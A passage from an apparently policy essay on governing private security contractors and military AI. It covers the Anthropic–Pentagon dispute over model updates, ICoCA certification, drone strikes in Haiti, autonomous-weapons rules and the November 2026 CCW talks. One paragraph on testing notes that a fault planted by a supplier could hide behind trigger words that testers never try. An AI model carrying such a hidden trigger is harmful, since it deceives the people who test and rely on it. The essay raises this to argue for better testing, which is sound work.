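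The courts disagreed most sharply about updates. A version of Claude does not change once delivered, so Anthropic can influence the Pentagon's use only by supplying a new one. Lin gave weight to the testing that the Pentagon and its contractors do before approving each new version. The D.C. Circuit replied that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so it will always need the next version and must trust whoever trains it.

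Tests can settle part of this, since a few hundred prompts would reveal whether a new version refused a whole class of lawful military requests. Rare faults are harder to find. If the model failed on one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 typical prompts would have a 90 per cent chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding nothing, and the Pentagon would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. Yet if the 100,000 people who use Maven each made one request a day, they would meet about ten such failures daily. A fault planted by a supplier could be rarer still, and testers might never try the words that trigger it. But the same is true of every company's model, as the government conceded in Lin's court, so this difficulty is a reason for better tests and several suppliers rather than for excluding only one.

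A contract could handle updates better than either side's position suggests. It could let the military keep the old version for a fixed period, require the supplier to disclose every known change in behaviour, and require both sides to agree on tests before delivery. For autonomous weapons, it could replace a permanent exclusion with a required level of accuracy in stated conditions. The supplier would not have to monitor combat under any of these terms, but someone would have to monitor compliance with a limit on use. The Pentagon would accept an inspector with a security clearance and access to the military's logs more readily than a company employee. That inspector would need more staff and independence than the officials assigned to supervise contractors in Iraq had.

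The people most at risk would still have no say. Anthropic's surveillance exclusion covered only Americans. If an autonomous weapon running on Claude had destroyed a bus in breach of the exclusion on such weapons, the passengers' families could not have enforced a promise that the military's contractors had made to Anthropic. Dickinson's third-party rights would give them a claim, but a government that would not accept limits from its own supplier is unlikely to grant such rights to foreign civilians.

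## Do voluntary codes and certification change conduct?

A contract binds only the buyer and seller, and the next buyer may set lower standards. In early 2006, the year before the Nisour Square shooting, Switzerland and the ICRC began work on standards for the whole security industry. This led to the Montreux Document, which is mainly for states, and then to a code of conduct for companies. Both are voluntary, so their influence depends largely on whether buyers insist on them.

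### Three states with different duties

Seventeen states agreed on the Montreux Document in September 2008. They included the United States and Britain, which hired many of the private military companies, and Iraq and Afghanistan, where the companies worked, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Montreux Document on Private Military and Security Companies (PMSCs)*. China also took part. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs reports that 61 states and three international organisations supported the document by 2026.

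The Montreux Document restates 27 existing obligations and adds 73 good practices, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Swiss Initiative comes alive*. One obligation is that a state that hires a company keeps its own duties under international humanitarian law. The good practices are advice, such as checking a company's past conduct before hiring it and making it train its staff in the law.

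The Montreux Document divides responsibility among the contracting state, which hires the company; the territorial state, where it works; and the home state, where it is based. Each role has a rough counterpart in military AI.

| Role | With a security company | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting state | Checks the company's record, writes limits into the contract and supervises the work | The deploying state tests the system, limits its use and trains its operators |
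| Territorial state | Licenses the company, registers its weapons and can expel it | The state where force is used may have no company or engineer on its soil to license |
| Home state | Licenses the export of services and can prosecute staff | The developer's home state can license exports of models and technical support |

This division works best when three different governments hold the three roles, because one can stop what another tolerates. Iraq could shut Blackwater out, even after the State Department had renewed its contract, because the guards and their vehicles were in Baghdad. But a targeting model can run on a server in Virginia and send coordinates to an aircraft that never lands in the country it bombs. The territorial state may also be the enemy, and the United States would not have asked Iran to license Maven.

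The United States is both the deploying state and the developer's home state for Maven, so the government that would have to restrain the supplier is also its main customer. Sales to allies separate the two roles to some extent, since Washington could refuse to export a system to an army that misused it. But the home state can be hard to identify if a company in one country trains a model and a company in another adapts it for targeting. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them, so there is little left to license.

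### From a signature to an audit

Fifty-eight companies signed the International Code of Conduct (ICoC) in November 2010, and more than 700 had signed by 2013. The Code lets guards fire at people only to stop an imminent threat to life or a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life. It also covers detention, vetting, incident reports and complaints. At first, signing required little of a company in practice, because no outside body checked whether it kept its promises.

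Governments, companies and civil society groups founded the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) in Geneva in 2013 to do that checking. Each holds four of the twelve board seats, so the companies cannot outvote the other two.

To be certified by ICoCA, a company first needs an outside audit against a recognised standard. The Pentagon requires PSC.1, an American standard published in 2012 by ASIS International, a professional body for security managers. An international standard, ISO 18788, followed in 2015. Both are management standards that require a company to assess the risks to human rights wherever it works, vet and train its guards, write rules on force, record incidents and correct its failures. An auditor reads the company's documents, interviews staff and visits some of its sites. National accreditation bodies check the auditors, and ICoCA decides which auditing firms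 to recognise. ICoCA also reviews the company's human rights record and policies before certifying it.

An auditor can confirm that a company has a training procedure without finding every guard who missed the training. Suppose 20 of a company's 400 guards are untrained, and the auditor checks 20 training files at random. There is about a 35 per cent chance that all 20 files will be in order. The company also pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a commercial reason not to be too strict.

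AI companies can already obtain certificates of this kind. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard, covers how an organisation manages the AI it develops or uses, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. Certification does not guarantee that a particular model works. A supplier could assess its risks, keep good records and pass the audit, and still sell a model that often mistakes buses for tanks at dusk.

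### What ICoCA has done with its powers

At the end of October 2025, ICoCA had 177 companies: 85 it had certified, 22 transitional members still working towards certification, and 70 affiliates. Eight governments and 60 civil society groups also belonged. ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025), which gives these figures, puts growth in company membership at nearly 18 per cent a year since 2022.

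*AI Broke the Code* (2025), by Asaf Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University, describes a significant decline in the number of participating companies and states. Lubin and ICoCA can both be right about the companies, because they seem to start from different points. Growth of 18 per cent a year implies roughly 110 companies in 2022, far fewer than the 700 that signed the Code when nobody checked compliance. Most of those 700 evidently did not think outside checks were worth the trouble.

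ICoCA has punished very few companies. In 2025 it received nine complaints against security companies and had seven active concerns about compliance, but it expelled no companies. It turned away nine more complaints because they concerned other kinds of business. There were five complaints in 2024, two of them about the use of force. ICoCA's *Registering a Complaint* counts 48 complaints from 2015 onwards and classes ten as violations of the Code by members.

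Ten violations in about a decade is more likely to mean that most victims do not know ICoCA exists than that its members behave well. More member companies work in Iraq than in any other country, yet the staff who take complaints speak English, French, Spanish, Italian and German, and may have to ask a civil society member to help with Arabic. Lubin points out that even when ICoCA receives a complaint, it cannot impose a binding settlement or compel anyone to produce documents.

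ICoCA also has little money to look for abuse. It spent about 2 million Swiss francs in 2024, of which 77,447 went on travel, or about 730 francs for each of the 106 countries and territories where its companies worked. It ran a deficit that cut its reserves by more than half. Industry dues provided 39 per cent of its income and governments most of the rest. The American contribution fell by almost half that year, and ICoCA names only the European Union, Switzerland and Britain as its government funders for 2025.

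When ICoCA does investigate, its remit covers only private security. In April 2024, UN experts raised allegations of human rights violations at the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania, where an ICoCA-certified company provided security. ICoCA visited that December, spoke to guards, managers, police and local people, and found no credible evidence against the company. It did not investigate the police, who also operate around the mine, because they were outside its remit. An AI certifier could face the same limit if it examined the supplier thoroughly but had no access to the army that used the software.

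None of these figures can show whether certification changes how guards behave. To find out, researchers would have to compare certified and uncertified companies doing similar work in the same places. Careful companies may be more willing to join, which would make certification look more effective than it is. Members also have to report incidents, which would make them look worse than companies that don't report theirs. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *The New Humanitarian Actors* (2026) judges that the Code and the Montreux Document have had limited effect, partly because the industry did not embrace them and governments lacked the will to enforce them.

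### The guards at Gaza's aid sites

Two operations that began in 2025 show how little the scheme can do when the customer does not insist on it. In May 2025, while Israel was blocking most UN aid to Gaza, the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation opened four food distribution sites with Israeli and American support, compared with the roughly 400 the UN had used. It worked through two American companies, Safe Reach Solutions and UG Solutions. Safe Reach hired UG Solutions, according to NDTV's *Inside An American Mercenary Group Accused Of War Crimes In Gaza*, and UG Solutions supplied armed guards, many of them veterans of US special forces.

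By 13 August the UN human rights office had counted 994 people killed near the sites while seeking food. It attributed most of the killings of aid seekers to the Israeli military, so the total is weak evidence about the guards' conduct. In July two of the contractors told the Associated Press that colleagues had fired live ammunition and thrown stun grenades as hungry people crowded the sites. UG Solutions told NDTV that its staff worked mainly with bullhorns, sound grenades and pepper spray, and did not carry out military activity.

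The Montreux roles hardly fit this arrangement. A private foundation, not a state, had hired the companies, and Israel controlled access to the territory while fighting a war there. The home state, the United States, backed the project. In a letter published by the International Commission of Jurists (2025) about three weeks after the sites opened, human rights groups warned the foundation and its contractors that they could be legally liable. The foundation kept the sites open until the ceasefire in October.

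ICoCA relies heavily on companies' fear of a bad reputation, but a bad reputation did not drive UG Solutions out of the market. After the ceasefire, the company said it would keep working in the region (The Intercept, 2025). By February 2026 it was discussing a new role in Gaza with the Trump administration's Board of Peace, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The UN's criticism may have deterred other customers, but it did not deter the Board, the customer that mattered for work in Gaza.

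### Armed drones in Haiti

In Haiti, contractors took part in the attacks themselves. The prime minister's government set up a task force in 2025 to fight the gangs that control much of the country, and hired Vectus Global, a company led by Blackwater founder Erik Prince. Nearly 200 foreign contractors now work with Haitian police officers. They fly small drones loaded with explosives, and a pilot wearing a headset watches through the drone's camera until it explodes, according to Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026). People therefore choose and attack the targets, so the drones are not autonomous weapons.

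Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed in about 140 drone strikes in Haiti between March 2025 and January 2026, or nearly nine per strike. The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to criminal groups, according to figures in Small Wars Journal (2026). The number of strikes rose from 29 between August and October to 57 between November and late January, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*.

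Those 60 people were about 5 per cent of the dead, but the true civilian share is probably higher, because nobody has reliably established who all the others were. Relatives and gang members told Il Post that the drones had killed hundreds of civilians. Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026) reports that more than 16 per cent of the victims in the UN's figures for July to September 2026 had no link to the gangs, but those figures cover ground operations as well as drone strikes.

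The drones have helped the police. A clergyman told Il Post that they had let officers take a checkpoint near Kenscoff, south of the capital, where gangs killed 164 civilians in July and August. Gangs have also left some central districts of Port-au-Prince. The strikes had slowed but not stopped by December 2026, and the clergyman doubted that the police had enough people to hold the ground.

Haiti is both the contracting state and the territorial state, so the government that should license and supervise the company also wants the strikes. The task force operates outside the normal oversight of the national police. The contract is secret, and Sophie Rutenbar, who used to work for the UN in Haiti, says in the Inter-American Dialogue's *What's Behind the Use of Drones in Haiti's Conflict?* that the public does not know its value.

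An American diplomat told a Senate committee in February 2026 that the State Department had licensed Vectus to export its services to Haiti, according to The Star's *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including 60 civilians* (2026). The United States, as the home state, therefore had the licensing power that the Montreux Document recommends, and used it to approve the work. It is also a member of ICoCA and has a seat on the board.

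Many of the strikes would be hard to reconcile with the Code's rule on imminent threats. But ICoCA hears complaints only about member companies, and its strongest sanction is expulsion. Haiti's government is not a member, so expelling a company would not have obliged the government to end a contract. The pilots in Haiti at least make identifiable decisions that a court could examine. If Vectus replaced them with software, it would need fewer people, and the Code's rules on vetting and training guards would apply to less of the work.

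### Should the Code cover AI developers?

The Code already covers some technology companies, because its definition of security services includes intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance in support of armed forces. Lubin thinks this is still too narrow and proposes three changes.

He would define security services by their effects. His example is the American company Anduril, which makes autonomous drones and surveillance towers and connects them through an AI platform called Lattice. Parts of that business probably fall under the Code, but it is less clear whether a database or a general-purpose program does. An effects test would cover a company whose software helps an army find targets, even if it employs no guards. It could also cover the cloud provider that hosts the software and the satellite operator that supplies the images. ICoCA already struggles to monitor 177 companies, so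 the definition would need a limit, such as including only suppliers that knew of the military use and adapted their product for it.

Lubin would also place duties on product design. The Code currently tells companies to take reasonable steps to keep anyone from using their goods and services to violate human rights or IHL. By the time an officer uses a targeting model, its developers have already chosen the training data, the labels and the display. A design duty would require the supplier in the bus example to test its model at dusk before delivery, instead of waiting for a customer to report a strike. Lubin adds that the Code forbids goods "derived from" violations, and he reads this as a possible basis for making a company delete a model it trained on unlawfully collected data.

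Lubin's third proposal concerns digital rights in war. IHL contains little on privacy or data protection, and human rights law lets governments limit privacy for national security. The Code bars companies from using national security to excuse crimes, but not to excuse every intrusive use of data. He wants the Code to specify what companies owe the people whose data they collect. This may be the hardest proposal to carry out, because a voluntary association would have to settle questions on which governments disagree.

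ICoCA has moved in the same direction, though slowly. It produced a toolkit on responsible technology with the foundation ICT4Peace, and in March 2025 it held a workshop on surveillance, drones and AI. It plans to add human rights indicators for technology to its monitoring and to approach companies that make the technology. Student researchers who worked with the association wrote *Developing Guidance on The Responsible Use of Drones by Private Security Companies* (Colonnello, Iynedjian and Touray, 2025). According to ICoCA's summary, it recommends that the Code cover drones and AI, and that it apply to technology companies that test weapons in conflict zones while supplying military aid. In November 2025 the association was still considering whether to revise the Code, fifteen years after companies first signed it.

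### The promises states have made about military AI

States have made separate promises about their own use of military AI. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it agree to review the legality of new systems, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, and train the people who use them. The declaration also says they should test each system for defined uses and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

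The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number supported a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed a set of 20 principles, Reuters reported. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

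Like the Montreux Document, these texts are not binding and leave the negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty to other forums. They are more specific than Montreux about testing and design, which suits software. But the political declaration mainly covers what a state does with its own systems, with much less on its duties as a supplier's home state. Neither process has produced an equivalent of ICoCA, with a public list of companies, outside audits and a complaints procedure, so a state can endorse the principles and still buy a targeting model from a company that has made no commitments.

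### Who would insist on a certificate?

ICoCA says the influence of security companies' customers makes good practice "mandatory, not optional". Since 2015, Swiss law has required companies that provide security services abroad from Switzerland to sign up to the Code, and the Pentagon's PSC.1 rule works similarly. Mining and energy companies hire many private guards, and some now ask for ICoCA membership, which gives guard companies that want their business a reason to pay for an audit.

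But a customer can ask for a certificate and then ignore how the contractor behaves, as the Pentagon's poor records of its own security contracts suggest. After its first official visit to Egypt, ICoCA also reported serious problems where buyers cared more about cost than quality. Certification is most likely to improve conduct when the customer can choose between companies, checks the work and is willing to pay more for a better supplier.

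Military AI suppliers sell mainly to governments, and the most important buyer, the Pentagon, has asked for fewer restrictions. Under its "any lawful use" policy, a supplier that adopted a strict code on autonomous weapons could lose work because of it, as Anthropic did. Banks and hospitals also buy general-purpose models and may demand certificates, but they will ask about privacy and medical errors, not whether the model can distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones.

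The Pentagon has reason to want software that works, so it might accept a certificate of performance even if it rejected a code that limited its use of a model. The certificate could show how often the model misclassifies buses, ambulances and other civilian vehicles as military ones in different light and weather. The supplier should not choose the test images or the laboratory, and each new version of the model should need a new test. Certification would address errors that an audit of the supplier's management could miss, though it would not stop an army from using an accurate model unlawfully.

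The 35 states that signed in A Coruña could also create demand by requiring the same tests in their own purchases. Even without the United States, they would be a large enough market to interest suppliers. But a supplier could sell them a tested version and an untested one elsewhere, so the certificate would have to name the exact version it covered.

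## Which decisions may not be delegated at all?

Certifying that a targeting model works, or limiting by contract when a guard may fire, makes sense only if the government may delegate the job at all. Other rules reserve certain decisions for public officials, or for people rather than machines. Governments wrote several such rules for contractors, but under most of them a contractor could still shape a decision without formally making it.

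### Work that only the government may do

US law reserves "inherently governmental" functions for government personnel. A 1998 statute defines them as work so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must do it. That definition leaves most cases undecided, so in 2011 the White House's procurement policy office published a list of examples. The list includes combat and the command of troops. It includes security work only in some situations, such as when guards reinforce a unit that is already fighting, or when the responsible official judges that the job could well turn into combat.

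The official who judges whether a job is likely to involve combat is often the one who needs the guards. Any convoy through Baghdad in 2007 might have ended in a firefight, but the State Department had almost nobody except contractors to escort its diplomats. If officials had forecast the risk honestly, the diplomats would have had to stay indoors. The Commission on Wartime Contracting thought the legal category of "inherently governmental" functions was a poor guide to such choices.

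Congress eventually set a firmer rule for interrogation. In December 2000 Patrick Henry, an assistant secretary of the Army, determined that tactical intelligence gathering was inherently governmental. Less than three years later the Army was short of interrogators in Iraq and hired some from CACI. In October 2009 Congress barred contractors from interrogating prisoners in the Pentagon's custody, unless the defense secretary found a temporary waiver vital to national security. By then the Army had been training more interrogators of its own, so it could comply. But the law still lets contractors interpret during interrogations and write the reports, although former Abu Ghraib prisoners had accused Titan's interpreters as well as CACI's interrogators of abuse.

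The Third Geneva Convention of 1949 reserves the post of commander in every prisoner-of-war camp for a commissioned officer from the regular forces of the state that holds the prisoners. The officer must have immediate authority over the camp, keep a copy of the convention, make sure the staff know its rules, and answer to the government for applying them. The Fourth Convention has a similar rule for interned civilians, though it also allows a civilian official to be in charge. A state can hire a company to cook for the prisoners or repair the fence, but not to run the camp.

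This rule is easy to check, because nobody has to decide where guarding ends and detention begins. But it does not guarantee decent treatment. Army officers were in charge at Abu Ghraib, and they let CACI's interrogators direct the military police.

### The mercenary convention and the UN draft

The UN's 1989 convention against mercenaries tried to ban a whole way of fighting for money by making it a crime to recruit, use, finance or train mercenaries, and a crime for a mercenary to take part in hostilities. But its main definition covers only people who meet all of several conditions. A mercenary must be specially recruited to fight in an armed conflict, be motivated essentially by private gain, and be promised much more pay than the hiring side's own soldiers of similar rank. The person must not be a national or resident of a party to the conflict, a member of its armed forces, or a soldier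 sent by another state on official duty.

Almost anyone with a lawyer can escape this definition. The historian Geoffrey Best joked that a mercenary who could not escape the similar definition in the 1977 protocol deserved to be shot, and his lawyer with him. The definition excludes nationals of a party to the conflict, such as the American guards at Nisour Square and Wagner's Russian fighters in Ukraine. The guards' employer could also say that it had hired them to protect diplomats, not to fight. Wagner's Russian fighters in Mali were not nationals of a party, but a prosecutor would have to prove what motivated each man.

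The convention came into force in 2001. Fewer than 40 states have joined, and none of them is a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Mali hired Wagner despite having joined.

A definition of autonomous weapons can fail in the same way. In 2018 China told other governments that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it described them by five features, including the lack of any way to switch them off and an ability to teach themselves in ways that exceeded human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, adding an off switch takes it outside the ban, which would then cover only weapons that hardly any army would want.

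For PMSCs, the UN's independent experts on mercenaries instead tried listing the functions that states may not outsource. Their 2010 draft convention would have forbidden outsourcing combat, taking prisoners, espionage and interrogation, among other things. The United States and Britain opposed a binding treaty and preferred the Montreux Document. In 2017 the UN Human Rights Council set up a working group of governments to try again. It told the group to draft a framework "without prejudging the nature thereof", so governments could discuss the contents without first agreeing that the result would bind them.

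The working group's 2025 text would prohibit contracting out combat, detention and interrogation. It was still a draft in 2026, sixteen years after the experts' version, so it bound no state. Its ban on contracting out detention is stricter than American practice, since the United States hires private companies to run prisons at home. Much would also depend on how the final text defined combat. Haiti's government, for example, could hardly deny that pilots who fly explosive drones into gang members are fighting, but it might call the work policing rather than combat.

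### The analyst who did not choose the target

Contractors banned from combat can still influence an American drone attack, because much of the work consists of watching and describing. The Air Force kept the targeting decision for its own personnel, but according to Dickinson, contractors who studied the video often became the experts on a place and could pick out patterns on the ground more easily than the soldiers they worked for. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that contractors also gave judgements that could affect targeting. The military relied on contractors partly because the campaign against Islamic State created more drone missions than it had pilots for.

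A strike in the Afghan province of Uruzgan in February 2010 shows how a contractor's analysis could influence a decision to attack. David Cloud reported in the *Los Angeles Times* the following year that an American civilian contractor had led the analysts in Florida who were watching a convoy through a Predator's camera. An Army captain on the ground, who relied partly on her analysis, ordered an attack on the vehicles. They were carrying civilians, and at least 15 died. The analysts had at one point reported a child, but the drone's crew in Nevada disputed this, and the warning that reached the troops was about adolescents.

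The contractor made no targeting decision, and her team's caution might have saved lives if the crew had passed it on. But the captain could not see the video, so he relied on other people's descriptions of the target. A rule that forbade contractors to "make targeting decisions" did not cover those descriptions.

An officer who approves a model's recommendation is in the captain's position, often with less information. The captain had hours to decide and several people who disagreed with one another. One of the officers who used Lavender said they had about 20 seconds per person. Phalanx operators also have little time, but an incoming missile leaves them no alternative, and stopping it doesn't require them to tell civilians from combatants.

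For most other targets, whether reviews are rushed depends on how many staff the military chooses to assign. One officer could review 1,000 targets in about five and a half hours at 20 seconds each. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 500 hours, or 63 officers working one eight-hour shift. The Pentagon could find 63 people to check the targets of a day like the first one of the Iran war, especially since armies plan many of the targets for an opening attack well in advance. A half-hour delay would lose some moving targets, but not fixed ones such as a school or a barracks.

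### Three ways to draw the line for AI

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Most versions of this standard require that the people using a weapon understand how it works, know enough about the place where they are using it, and can step in before it does something unlawful. Governments disagree about each of these requirements. Supporters have used the phrase both for cases where a commander chooses only the area and the hour and for cases where a commander approves each target, which helps to explain why so many states accept it. ThePrint reported that the text diplomats were discussing in Geneva in March 2026 had a longer formula, "context appropriate human judgment and control".

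The United States prefers the term "judgment" to "control". Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires engineers to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term with no fixed level. In the American view, people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and nobody has to steer it or confirm each target.

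The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and rewrote it on 25 January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new version kept the old ambiguity. The new version does require the Pentagon to test a weapon under realistic conditions, and three of the most senior Pentagon officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use. The deputy defense secretary can waive that review when there is an urgent military need.

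The directive is the Pentagon's best-known rule on human judgement, and its scope matters more than the adjective it uses for that judgement. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, or to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that ranks targets for an officer is not a weapon, so the directive does not cover Maven. It would cover a small drone that picks out a tank by itself, but not a program that lists 1,000 buildings as targets.

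The 2023 text appears to be the latest that the Pentagon has published, but it will probably change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. According to *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026), the memorandum also revoked restrictions from Joe Biden's presidency and required agencies to end contracts with companies that try to limit the government's use of their AI. Any looser wording in the directive would therefore come just as suppliers lost the power to add their own limits.

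Congress could make the standard harder to change. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defense bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the bill passed, a defense secretary could no longer drop the phrase by rewriting a directive, but could still decide what counts as appropriate.

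The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons by target and by circumstance. In a paper for the final expert meeting before the November conference, the ICRC (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that people design or use to target humans directly. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. This would exclude bridges and lorries, which become lawful targets only through their use or position, because a machine would have to infer that from the situation. Since 2021 the ICRC has also called for a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects, and for limits on how long and over how large an area a weapon may operate. Its underlying concern, set out in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), is that users probably won't know whom or what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

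These rules are much easier to apply than a standard of "meaningful" or "appropriate" control, since an engineer can tell whether a weapon's software looks for people. They would not protect the bus at dusk, because a weapon that mistakes a bus for a tank would appear from its settings to be attacking an object that is military by nature. The limits on area and time would protect the passengers better by keeping the weapon off roads that civilians use. The ban would not have covered Lavender either, because an officer made the formal decision.

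### What happened in Geneva in November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. They hold a review conference about every five years. After the 2021 conference failed to start negotiations, a group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

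Support for a treaty had grown in the meantime. In September 2025, 42 states told the group they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), the coalition that campaigns for a treaty. By October 2026 the number had risen to 50, including France and Germany. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays a *Guardian* story, reports that these 50 states wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable, and Britain did not join the 50. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to one.

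The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on a protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the wording through the week. Løvold publishes with a group that wants a treaty, so the account is partisan, but it is the most detailed. At the start of the week, a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support. By Thursday evening its main parts were all in square brackets, which diplomats use for disputed words. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term few delegates could explain, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. Around two on Saturday morning the text was an offer to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".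 Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text by half past three.

The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft it and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. According to Jurist, Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and the United States wanted voluntary norms. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

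The date in the original proposal survived, but states' obligation to act by then is far weaker. In 2028 they will have to settle the question they postponed, and Russia and the United States will each still have a veto. Even if both drop their opposition, a CCW protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states have ratified it, and it binds only the states that accept it. A binding rule is therefore unlikely to apply to any state before 2029. But the experts can now draft provisions, which their predecessors had not agreed to do when talks began.

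### Two kinds of deadlock

Efforts to regulate private military and security companies and autonomous weapons have stalled for the same reason. The governments that delegate the most force would lose the most from a ban, and they argue that existing law is good enough. In each case they could also point to a voluntary text, the Montreux Document for companies and the American declaration for military AI.

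The two forums fail in different ways, though. The Human Rights Council can adopt a text by majority vote, so opponents of a treaty on PMSCs cannot stop one, but they can refuse to join it. It might then end up like the mercenary convention, which no permanent member of the Security Council has joined. In the CCW, the major powers take part and can block a text altogether. The *CCW Report*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the meetings, describes how some states have refused to confirm the rules of procedure or blocked observers, so that delegates spent their time on procedure.

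Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the CCW. When the CCW produced only weak rules on landmines in 1996, Canada and others negotiated a ban outside it and had a treaty within 20 months. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, had recommended following that example by 2021. Supporters could also go through the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024, 166 states voted there for a resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Leaving the CCW would produce a treaty soon, and probably a strong one, but it would not include the armies that are furthest ahead in these weapons.

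### Do bans work better than regulation?

Those who favour bans can cite the 1997 landmine treaty. More than 160 states joined it and destroyed over 50 million stored mines. *Landmine Monitor*, which campaigners publish, recorded about 25 casualties a day in 1999 and nine in 2013. Some of that fall came from clearing old mines and from wars ending, but the treaty also brought in funding for much of the clearance and made the weapon disreputable, even among some governments that never signed.

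The history of contractors also supports banning the delegation of some decisions outright. The rules on armed guards failed largely because there were too few inspectors, and a ban is easier to supervise. A ban is also easier to introduce before a government comes to depend on what it would forbid, as the State Department depended on Blackwater. For example, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned blinding lasers in 1995, when hardly any army had them.

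The case against a ban starts from the same landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared a Russian invasion, and Russia had never joined. States that accept a ban in peacetime may abandon it when a neighbour that ignores it threatens them. The pressure to do so would be stronger with autonomous weapons. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish an attack alone gets through jamming that makes others crash.

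A breach is also harder to detect. An inspector who opens a landmine can tell what sets it off. Two drones may differ only in a line of software that makes one wait for a pilot's approval, and an update can remove that line overnight. A ban can also push delegation into a form it does not mention. Contractors barred from combat moved into analysing video, and an army barred from using autonomous weapons could give the same AI model to an officer who approves every recommendation.

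The evidence favours a narrow ban over a broad one. The American rule on interrogation bars specified people from one activity, and it is firmer than the rule on guards, which depends on a forecast. The limit on AI that the strongest powers have found easiest to accept is narrower still. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was only a statement, but it concerned a decision that very few people can make and that neither government wanted to delegate.

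A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have some of the same clarity. A drone pilot could still pick out an enemy vehicle and leave the last few seconds of flight to software, so an army could keep its best answer to jamming. Some governments would refuse the ban or cheat, but that is a poor reason to reject it, since others might also break the rule against shooting prisoners.

Decision-support systems need regulation in any case, because governments are unlikely to ban software that helps analysts find tanks. The rule on prison camps is a better model for them than the directive's flexible wording. A treaty, or a defence ministry acting alone, could make a commissioned officer responsible for each targeting system in use. Just as a camp commander must keep a copy of the convention, the officer would have to keep the system's test results. The officer would also have to make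 sure that everyone who approves targets knows those results, and set a minimum time for each review. In the bus example, the officer would have had to read the 20 results marked wrong and decide what to do about the road at dusk.

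## Who finds out what happened, and who can act on it?

An officer has more reason to read a targeting system's test results if someone may later ask about them. After a bad strike, someone has to obtain the records, and someone with authority over the people involved has to be willing to act on them. In the Nisour Square case, the State Department knew within hours which guards had been there, but a separate office, the Justice Department, wanted convictions.

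### Cameras in the convoys

Before that shooting, the State Department learned about Blackwater's use of force mainly from Blackwater. In October 2007 the staff of a House committee added up the company's own reports and counted 195 shootings by its guards since the start of 2005. The guards had fired first in 163 of them.

That month Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice ordered the agents and cameras into every Blackwater convoy and had radio traffic recorded. In December the State Department and the Pentagon agreed on common rules for using force and for reporting and investigating shootings. Agencies also had to enter their contractors in a Pentagon database called SPOT, so officials could find out which contractors were in the country and who employed them.

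Camera footage from Nisour Square might have shown whether anyone fired at the guards. Prosecutors could have used it freely because footage isn't a statement, and it might have saved them years of trouble over the statements the guards were compelled to make.

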